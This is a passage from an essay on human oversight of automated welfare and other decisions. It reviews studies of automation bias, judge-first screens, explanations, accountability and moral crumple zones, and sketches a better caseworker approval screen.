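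Polish profiling seems to fit this description, although Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur don't use the term. The ministry decided roughly how many people should go into each profile, then presented the results as an objective assessment of each person. It refused to release the formula until a court ruled in 2016 that the formula was public information. The ministry said unemployed people would lie to get a better profile if they knew how the scoring worked. Any questionnaire carries that risk, but it doesn't explain why the public couldn't know that the ministry had chosen the proportions in advance.

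Organisations can also hide responsibility by pointing to a person instead of the algorithm, which is Green's objection to human oversight policies. The Polish ministry could have used both defences, telling an unhappy claimant that the profile was scientific and telling a critic of the software that a counsellor always had the final say.

Agency laundering concerns what outsiders can find out, while disowning concerns what one person believes. The ministry's staff had no false belief about who had set the proportions, since they had written the target down in an internal report. Conversely, an office could publish its formula, name the official responsible for it and answer every complaint honestly, and one of its caseworkers might still convince herself that the system had stopped a payment when she had approved stopping it. Investigators can look for laundering in documents and in the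 replies that claimants receive, but they won't learn from those sources what the caseworker privately thinks.

What an organisation tells its staff can still shape what they believe. The ministry taught Polish counsellors, through its handbook, that profiling identified people with poor job prospects, and the formula was secret. A counsellor would have been wrong to conclude that the profile was a neutral fact about a client and that nobody had decided to deny him help, but she would have been believing what her employer told her, with little evidence against it. Before we accuse such an official of self-deception, we need to know what her employer allowed her to find out.

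## Screen designs and what trials of them found

An employer also chooses what its staff see when they approve a recommendation. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that distances people from their actions and makes them feel less accountable for the harm. This is close to Bandura's idea that people excuse themselves by pointing to an authority. Cummings's buffer is anything that makes this excuse available, such as an automated recommendation.

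Cummings wrote mainly about weapons, but one of her examples comes from hospitals. APACHE is a scoring tool that helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors only to consult it. Cummings worried that because its recommendations had been consistently accurate, overworked staff would start to accept them by default, and could then tell themselves that the computer had switched off the life support.

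Cummings's paper makes an argument and does not report a trial. Its best evidence is Milgram's finding that people were less willing to give electric shocks to someone close by. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when he was out of sight. In Milgram's own account, 60% refused when the victim was in the same room, and 70% when they had to hold his hand on a shock plate. Distance clearly mattered, but Milgram did not test screen designs. Cummings also criticised a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She may be right that the dog made planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning, but she did not compare them with planners who worked without it.

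A new screen could improve decisions, make reviewers feel more responsible, or give them a more accurate belief about who decided, and it could easily do one of these without the others. Suppose a caseworker approves a suspension without opening the file, and the new wording on a button leads her to believe the judgement was hers. She feels more responsible, but the decision is no better and her belief about who decided is less accurate.

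### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

A judge-first design hides the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view. This should reduce rubber-stamping, because she can't copy an answer she hasn't seen. It should also reduce automation bias, because she reads the evidence before she knows what the system recommended. Researchers class it as "cognitive forcing", a term for designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think.

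In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs. They analysed answers from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

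| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Results didn't differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so there was no sign that making people judge first worked better than making them wait or click.

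Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on questions where the AI was wrong, but by only 1 point overall. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, forcing must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which forcing made people rely less on both correct and incorrect advice.

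The trade-off gets worse as systems improve. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 suspensions a system recommends are wrong, and forcing has the same effects on a caseworker. She would stop about 6 more wrongful suspensions but reject about 48 more correct recommendations. An office might accept this if wrongful suspensions do far more harm than missed ones. These figures are only illustrative, since forcing could affect a trained caseworker quite differently.

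Forcing also seemed to help people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition". Buçinca and colleagues divided participants into two groups by this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the group that enjoyed thinking more, but only from 3% to 6% in the other group, a rise that could have been chance. However, both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient. The group that enjoyed thinking more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, so the reviewers who benefit most may also be more likely to complain.

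Results in professional tasks are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had more success with trainee teachers in China. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. The AI's advice was misleading on half of the scenarios. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had made their own choices before seeing it were correct 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it at the start. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%.

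Judging first brought the accuracy of trainees given misleading advice back to roughly that of a group without AI. It also made them less overconfident. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17 points on average, compared with 32 points for those who didn't judge first. This was mostly because they were right more often. When they were wrong, they were almost as confident as the others.

Few offices would keep a system that was wrong half the time, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The difference when the advice is good is also uncertain, because Yan's study was too small to rule out a moderate loss like the one the meal experiment implies.

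Yan could also count how often advice changed the minds of trainees who judged first. Misleading advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one 10.3% of the time, and good advice turned a wrong answer into a correct one 19.5% of the time. Yan couldn't calculate this for the other group because nobody, including the trainees, knew what they would have chosen without advice. A judge-first screen therefore gives a reviewer a record of her own opinion from before the system could influence it, which most screens don't. That record would help correct her beliefs about who decided, even if her decisions got no better.

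### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported a less encouraging test of judging first in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). The 48 participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI.

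The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, another clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

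Judging first did not improve performance overall. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the judge-first group scored 52% and the other group 65%, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The change in results over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. But with only 24 people in each group, a simple comparison of their last-block averages falls just short of statistical significance, so the trial is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

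The judge-first group's original answers were no less accurate at the end of the experiment than at the beginning. But in the last block, their final answers were clearly worse than their original ones, so the physicians must have abandoned correct judgements to agree with a system that was always wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. The physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the system did, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Only three people in each group mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

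Reviewers who must record a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation can therefore still abandon that judgement afterwards. Yan's trainees may have resisted the AI's advice better than the physicians did because they had to choose a reason along with each plan, which gave them something to weigh against the advice. The physicians recorded only "normal" or "abnormal" and their confidence, and they had been given a very high accuracy figure for the AI. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

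The trial also suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on individual doctors to notice when a system is failing. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice because they can monitor results across many patients.

### Several options that work

People in the drone experiment felt less responsible when they had only one action available than when they had two or more. To keep people from disowning a decision, a designer could replace a single "approve" button with several choices. The caseworker might be able to suspend the payment, ask for proof while the payment continues, or pass the case to someone who can check payroll records. Each option has to take effect, because people can respond even to controls that do nothing.

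Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to rate how well three fictional applicants suited a job. Participants gave a rating, saw a recommendation and rated the applicant again. The researchers measured its influence with a standard formula called the weight of advice:

(final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

If someone rates an applicant 40, sees a recommendation of 80 and changes the rating to 50, the weight of advice is 0.25, because the rating moved a quarter of the way toward the recommendation. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

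| What participants could do or read | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| See the AI's recommendation | 0.06 |
| Set the AI's priorities (which had no effect) | 0.30 |
| Read that a colleague had used the AI to form the recommendation | 0.25 |
| Read that an experienced colleague had verified the recommendation | 0.33 |

Only the last group differed significantly from the first under the researchers' strict threshold, although the group with useless settings came close. If that effect is real, pretend controls make people follow a system more. Zysk and colleagues treat greater use of the advice as a benefit, but they didn't test whether the advice was good. Their results are more of a warning for approval screens, because a caseworker who reads "Checked by a colleague" may check less carefully herself. If the colleague also assumed that someone else would look, nobody may have judged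 the case.

### The case for each side

A screen could also show the best arguments for and against suspending the payment. The caseworker might read that the claimant bought a one-way ticket in March, and that a local employer paid him in May. This could reduce automation bias by drawing her attention to the contrary evidence. It could also make over-claiming less likely, because she would see that a reasonable person might have decided differently. In the coin-flip trial, the agent seldom gave analysts a chance to see this.

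*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* goes further and recommends that people think of an alternative themselves before they see the recommendation or its explanation. They would then ask what evidence would distinguish the two possibilities and what would show that the AI was wrong. If the system suspects emigration, for instance, a caseworker might think of a long holiday and look for wages or a school record from after the trip. This advice comes from a theory of how people generate hypotheses, not from a trial, though it fits the finding that early advice can keep people from thinking of other ideas.

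Another approach is for the AI to respond to the person's own reasoning. *AI help me think but for myself* used an investment task to compare an assistant that built on people's stated reasons with one that only made recommendations. The assistant that built on their reasons fitted better with their own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that made recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use. An assistant that starts from what a caseworker already thinks may therefore preserve her contribution but miss what she has overlooked.

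In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn of another risk, that explanations matched to a person's own criteria can steer their decisions, especially if the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. If a system learned that a caseworker cared about payroll records, it could mention payroll in every explanation. She would find the argument convincing and could easily mistake it for her own.

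Showing both sides can also make an obvious case look difficult. The same system writes both arguments, so someone would need to check that it doesn't regularly write weak arguments against its own recommendation.

### Explanations

Showing reviewers the reasons behind a recommendation may help them spot bad ones, as many designers hope, but this seems to depend on how easy the reasons are to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A reason such as "Probably no longer resident" gives the caseworker nothing to check. "No return flight after 3 March" is better, provided she can open the travel record with one click and knows that the person may have come home by ferry.

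Another form of cognitive forcing is to give people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting text. People relied on wrong suggestions less with partial explanations than with none, and least with full explanations.

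Explanations may also change whether people feel a decision is theirs. Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, gave 557 business students workplace scenarios with AI recommendations. Half saw a brief recommendation, and half saw six to eight bullet points of reasons. The students then rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.84 with a brief recommendation and 3.73 with detailed reasons.

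Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons gives people the impression that the AI has already done the analysis and they only need to approve it. This is plausible, but the difference is only about a tenth of a point, and calling it "robust" overstates it. Their measure combined ownership with control, authority and personal responsibility. They did not measure how good the students' decisions were, so the students who felt less ownership may have been correctly recognising that the AI had done more of the thinking.

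In a simulated driving task, explanations had the opposite effect. *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, reports that automation reduced people's feeling of control and that explanations partly restored it. Explanations worked best when they combined "proximal" and "distal" reasons, presumably the reason for the immediate manoeuvre and the wider goal it served. They worked less well when people had stated what they intended and the car did something else. That is reassuring, because an explanation shouldn't make people feel in control when the car has just acted against their stated intention. But the explanations may have changed only how people felt, without giving them any more influence over the car.

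### Written reasons

Requiring written reasons only for rejections may discourage good and bad objections alike, as the greenhouse-gas experiment suggested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested a similar rule in a randomised trial with 129 students. About half had to write a brief justification each time they accepted or rejected an AI's suggestion for their writing, while the others only had to choose.

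Requiring the same paperwork for agreeing and disagreeing removes the penalty for disagreeing, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks harder. After a week, the caseworker will probably have a stock sentence ready to paste. If she writes her reasons after reading the recommendation, she can also borrow the system's argument, as the analysts did with their agent's. Writing that argument down could strengthen her belief that she came up with it herself.

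Reasons written before the recommendation appears are more informative, because they can't have come from it. They could also be as short as a required click on the record that most influenced the caseworker. She would have to open the file to do this, and a later reader could see whether that record supports her decision.

### Showing who will be affected

Cummings's argument suggests that the screen should make the consequences of approval harder to ignore, so that people are less likely to think of it as a technical step. Instead of a case number, a caseworker might see that approving will stop a family's payment tonight, how much the family will lose, and how long it usually takes to restore a payment stopped by mistake. Milgram's experiments give some reason to expect this to change what people do, but a line of text is a much weaker reminder than a person in the same room.

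Consequences can also build up across separate approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studied AI agents whose actions may each be acceptable but together break a rule. Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens. Two screens contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other linked them to show the actions' combined effect. Comparing these two isolates the effect of how information is organised, rather than the amount of it. A benefits office has a similar problem if different caseworkers stop a family's housing support and Child Benefit in the same week, and neither sees that the family has nothing left.

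More vivid consequences won't necessarily improve decisions. Photographs could make the caseworker more lenient towards people who look like her, and a sad story could persuade her to continue a payment the claimant isn't entitled to. Plain facts about money and timing are less likely to bias her in these ways. The screen should also show what happens if she wrongly lets a payment continue, or it will push her towards one answer.

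### "I decide" and signed statements

Changing the words on a button is the easiest of these designs to make. "Approve recommendation" describes the caseworker as responding to the system, whereas "Suspend this payment" describes what she is about to do. "I have decided to suspend this payment" could discourage her from disowning the decision, but it could also make her say something false. For example, a temporary worker under orders to suspend every flagged payment would have to click "I have decided" hundreds of times, and the clicks would mostly protect the office from blame.

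A signed statement has the same weakness unless it says something that can be checked. An auditor learns very little from "I take responsibility for this decision", but the office can compare "I opened the payroll record and found no wages after March" with its computer logs. *When No One Owns the Judgment* recommends identifying the points where human judgement matters most and making ownership explicit there, rather than keeping exhaustive records of how people used AI.

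The best-known evidence that signatures change behaviour has been discredited. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage reports from customers of a car insurance company. In 2020, the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, retracted the paper.

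Even if the result had been genuine, it would have had little bearing on approval screens. The study compared signing early with signing late, rather than with not signing at all, and it concerned honesty about facts that people already knew. A caseworker can sign honestly and still be mistaken about how much her judgement contributed to the decision.

### Feeling more ownership without contributing more

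Most of these trials measured either the quality of people's decisions or how they felt about them, but not both.

| Trial | Effect on decisions | Effect on feeling that the decision was one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: cognitive forcing | Better when the AI was wrong, no overall gain | Not measured |
| Yan: judging first | Better with misleading advice, no clear difference with good advice | Not measured |
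| Schlicker and colleagues: judging first | No overall gain | Not reported |
| Zysk and colleagues: control and verification | Verification made people use the advice more; quality not measured | Not measured |
| Margondai and colleagues: detailed explanations | Not measured | Slightly weaker |

None of these trials tested whether people were right about who had decided, so a designer who relies only on ownership ratings could choose a screen that makes reviewers' beliefs less accurate.

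Those ratings seem fairly easy to raise. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several chatbots that made people do extra work while writing, and all of them increased users' sense of ownership compared with ordinary ChatGPT. Some users probably did contribute more, since several said that ownership came from putting in their own ideas and thinking. But their answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One design, "User Echo", raised ownership ratings comparatively little, yet it was the second most common answer when people were asked which interface gave them the greatest sense of ownership.

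A caseworker might type a sentence, move a slider that does nothing and then accept whatever the system recommended. She would have worked harder and might feel more responsible, but her judgement would have contributed nothing to the decision. Her role would be unlike directing a human paralegal, which is how one respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* described using AI.

An office could detect this by running the test with invented claims and randomised recommendations on both the old and new screens. If the new screen raised caseworkers' estimates of their own influence but not their actual influence, the office should reject it, even if staff liked it.

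### The caseworker's new screen

A better screen would first show the caseworker the evidence, with the travel record and a note of its known weaknesses next to the claimant's recent payroll entries. It would also show how much the family would lose and when.

The recommendation would stay hidden until she had chosen what to do and clicked on the record that mattered most to her decision. This would help very little if every case in her queue came from the system, because she could predict the recommendation. The office would have to mix in ordinary claims, as DWP does.

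She could suspend the payment, continue it while asking for proof, continue it without further action, or refer the case to someone with more training. Each option would require the same number of clicks and a short reason. The buttons would be labelled with what happens to the payment, with no "approve" button.

The recommendation would then appear with the fact behind it, a link to the source, and the strongest fact against it. She could keep her answer or change it, and if she changed it, the screen would prompt her to name the piece of evidence that had persuaded her. This step responds to the heart-sound trial, in which physicians gave up correct answers to agree with a bare "normal" or "abnormal". She might still defer to the system too easily, so the office would need to track the system's errors itself.

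The computer would store both of her answers. Once a month, she could see how often she had changed her mind to match the system and, on invented claims with known answers, how often switching was a mistake. For example, she might learn that she had disagreed with the system in 30 cases, switched to its answer in 24, and been right in about half of the switches the office could check. Of all the changes, this one most directly targets her beliefs about who decided. But it is untested, and she might dismiss the figures or remember only the flattering ones.

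The evidence for the rest of the screen is uneven. Trials give some support to judging first and to explanations that are easy to check, though most of those trials used simple tasks with no real claimants. The drone experiment suggests that giving her a real choice of actions would make her feel more responsible. The case for the button wording and for showing facts about the family rests on argument, not trials. The new screen leaves out a signature because there is no good evidence that one would help.

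It would also be slow, because she would have to read every file, and some of them twice. An office that can't spare the time could use the full screen for the suspensions that would do the most harm and a random sample of the others. The office would also have to train her to read a payroll record, since otherwise she would only be recording a guess before she saw the system's answer.

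## Accountability, power to override and the law

A caseworker whose screen shows her all the evidence and gives her four working options may still approve nearly everything if her manager resents every rejection. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists organisations as one of three influences on automation bias, alongside users and technical design. Managers choose whom the caseworker answers to, how many files she gets and how much trouble a rejection causes her. Lawmakers and courts decide when her approval counts as a human decision.

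### Having to explain yourself

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight simulator to test whether accountability makes people follow an automated aid less blindly. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable. Making students accountable for their speed, or for keeping the joystick symbol on its target, did not have this effect. Judging benefits office staff by how many cases they clear may therefore fail to reduce such errors.

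Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to how well pilots performed. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis run afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. If the feeling does cause the checking, an office has to get its reviewers to feel accountable, and telling them that they are may not be enough.

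Reminders of responsibility seem weak on their own. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which emphasising people's responsibility for the final decision didn't help. People chose suitable candidates more often when they learned about the AI's error rates and biases, or when they saw several separate ratings instead of one overall score.

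Other small experiments suggest that accountability can change what people do. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

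In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Accountability may therefore change people's behaviour without changing how accountable they say they feel, although Wilkins measured this with a single new question. He also notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, and they may fade if, for example, caseworkers stop expecting to be interviewed.

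Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on when accountability helps in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgements. These conditions are demanding, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

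Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, explain why the timing of accountability and the audience matter. People who haven't yet committed themselves can easily agree with their audience if they know what it thinks. If they don't know its views, they have to anticipate objections from several directions. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

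A caseworker who knows that her manager favours suspensions can satisfy him by suspending. If she has to explain herself only when a claimant complains, she will probably defend approving the system's recommendation, and may become more certain that she judged a case she barely looked at. It would be better to tell her before she opens the file that an auditor who hasn't seen the recommendation may ask for her reasons.

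### Good procedure or good results

The auditor could judge how the caseworker reached her decision (process accountability) or whether the decision turned out to be right (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. People who answer for their methods search for information more thoroughly, give more realistic probabilities and are less inclined to keep investing in something that is failing. Process accountability is also fairer when luck plays a large part. A caseworker who reads the records properly and suspends a claimant who later proves eligible has not necessarily done anything wrong.

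But Patil and her co-authors doubt that these results apply directly to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants were not told which methods their evaluators favoured, so they had to work out what they could defend. In an office, everyone knows the approved procedure and can follow it without thinking. The caseworker, for example, opens the payroll record because the auditor will check that she did.

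The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. Participants who were accountable for their methods usually got an interview, which may have made them feel the researchers valued their views, while some who were accountable for results got only bonuses. Small differences in wording can matter too. "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" is friendlier than "justify your views", and an anxious reviewer might answer it more honestly.

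Holding people accountable for outcomes can work better over a longer period. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew. Those held accountable for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge. But unlike forecasters, caseworkers often don't find out what happened.

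The caseworker might also override the system too often. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a decision rule the researchers had given them. Overriding a poor system would help claimants, but if the system was good, she could make more mistakes than it would.

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) recommends testing new accountability rules in controlled field trials before relying on them. The recommendation was for intelligence agencies, but a benefits department could run such a trial more easily because it makes thousands of similar decisions.

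### Test cases and feedback

Airports have used planted test cases for years. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the machine then shows whether it was a test. It also shows a message if she misses a test image.

The tests partly counter the prevalence effect by making targets less rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after the feedback stopped and targets became rare again.

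A benefits office could create the same conditions. If ten of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, adding 40 invented claims with wrong recommendations would raise the share of errors from 1% to almost 5%. The caseworker would have more reason to look, and she would learn at once if she missed something. The comparison with airports is imperfect because a screener looks for an object in a picture, while a caseworker has to notice that two records contradict each other.

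Managers should also be cautious about ranking staff by how many planted errors they catch. If a caseworker catches 16 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. Twenty tests are enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not to show that this caseworker is better than a colleague who caught 14.

Feedback on real cases is harder to provide. When the caseworker suspends a payment, the claimant may send proof that he still lives in the country, and the office can tell her she was wrong. When she lets a payment continue, the office may never check whether the claimant has left. She would then hear only about her mistaken suspensions and might become too reluctant to suspend payments. To correct this, the office would have to investigate a random sample of the payments she allowed.

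Some of the results would still mislead her. A claimant who loses his entitlement because he didn't answer a long letter may have been eligible. Even prompt, accurate feedback is not enough, since Douer and Meyer's student inspectors learned the right answer after every item and still relied too much on what they saw themselves.

### Time to read the file

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found in *Meaningful human involvement* that large numbers of cases can make human review uneven. Employers who used automated recruitment tools could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. Managers tended to consider the high scorers and were unlikely to look at lower scorers' answers.

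An office could limit how many cases each person reviews. US federal regulations already prohibit laboratory technicians from examining more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and each laboratory must set a personal limit for every technician based on their performance. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of each technician's negative cases. This gives some protection against a tired technician who stops seeing abnormal cells, because her mistakes are most likely to be among the cases she judged negative.

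The main reason to limit caseloads is that caseworkers can't read files they don't have time for. A limit can't make them read the files, though, and there is little direct evidence that limits reduce automation bias.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer may not improve oversight, because each reviewer may rely on the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in a detection task as people working alone. Psychologists call this tendency to make less effort in a group "social loafing".

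Pairs in Skitka's flight simulator did no better than people working alone. The pilot pressed the buttons, while both partners were responsible for watching the instruments. The co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, and so was not free to concentrate on checking. Busy supervisors may be in a similar position.

Suppose a caseworker working alone catches 80% of wrong recommendations. If an equally careful colleague independently reviews the same files, and either can stop a suspension, together they should catch 96%. But if each relaxes because the other will also check, and catches only half, together they catch 75%, which is worse than one careful person. Each would have to catch more than about 55% for the pair to beat 80%. These figures are optimistic, because two people often miss the same errors.

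A second reviewer shares responsibility for the decision if she judges the file without seeing her colleague's answer and has enough time to do so properly. If she only countersigns, she probably dilutes responsibility. Her countersignature could also make the first caseworker's belief about who decided less accurate, because that caseworker can attribute the decision to a colleague as well as to the system.

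### What it costs to disagree

The caseworker's choice may depend on what each mistake would cost her personally. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Approving a wrong recommendation costs her *a* in blame, rejecting a correct one costs her *b*, and any rejection costs her *c* in extra work. If she cares only about these costs, she will reject the recommendation when

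p > (b + c) / (a + b)

If she would get the same blame for either mistake and rejecting takes no extra work, she rejects anything she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong rejection brings three times as much blame as a wrong approval, she needs to be more than 75% sure that it's wrong. Extra paperwork that she minds half as much as the blame also raises the threshold to 75% when both mistakes bring equal blame. The claimant's lost income matters in the formula only if it affects how much blame she gets.

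Real reviewers care about more than the trouble an override causes them. Child-welfare supervisors in Pennsylvania often overrode a mandatory label even though they had to document their reasons. Polish employment counsellors, who faced warnings and possible checks, almost never changed a profile. These offices differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the paperwork mattered.

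According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), reviewers need the authority to override a system and confidence that they will not be penalised for using it. A policy can grant the authority, but the confidence is harder to create because staff will notice what happens to the first colleague who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

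### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who takes the blame in this way protects the technology and the organisation that runs it.

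One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water. A light in the control room made it appear closed, but the light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators, who had acted on their instrument readings.

A less clear example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Green recounts that the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief called the work on the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

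The detective could have investigated further, so some of the blame was fair. Elish's term fits better when a person has almost no chance to prevent the harm, as when a temporary worker must approve suspensions without access to payroll records. In Detroit, blaming the detective distracted attention from the larger decision to use such an unreliable system.

Ordinary people don't always blame the human more when an AI is involved. *The algorithm let them do it, the algorithm helped them do it* presented participants with biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and a human adviser's contribution had about the same effect. But these participants had no system to defend, unlike a police chief or a software company, and Elish's argument is mainly about how such organisations explain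 their failures.

The prospect of unfair blame could also distort what a reviewer believes. If the caseworker expects to take all the blame for a bad suspension, she has more reason to persuade herself that she had no part in it. If the department openly accepted responsibility for choosing the system and for its error rate, her share would be smaller and might be easier to admit.

### Green's case against oversight rules

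Green thinks that the rules requiring human oversight are part of the problem. In his survey, 20 policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, though together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree, understand how the algorithm works and consider all the relevant information.

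His main objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. American judges, for instance, often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Offices usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet they rely on the same staff to find its mistakes.

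Green argues that the policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that a person would review. Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust system acceptable. For example, if it is wrong for police to track people by their faces, it would still be wrong if reviewers caught every mistaken match.

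He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision and giving evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

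Under this proposal, people alone would decide when a case needs individual judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions when little judgement is needed. In the remaining cases, people would normally decide without the algorithm unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Agencies would test it with ordinary people, then with professionals, and keep monitoring it once in use.

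HMRC's Child Benefit checks show why the monitoring is essential. HMRC used experienced staff in the pilot but temporary staff in the later rollout, so an approval based on the pilot would have given the public very little information about the rollout.

Approving bodies could also become rubber stamps. A city councillor with a long technical report and a vote that evening is in a similar position to the caseworker with her queue, and may know even less about the subject. Green accepts that getting the public to participate properly is still an unsolved problem. Publication would at least let journalists and claimants' groups find faults that the councillors missed.

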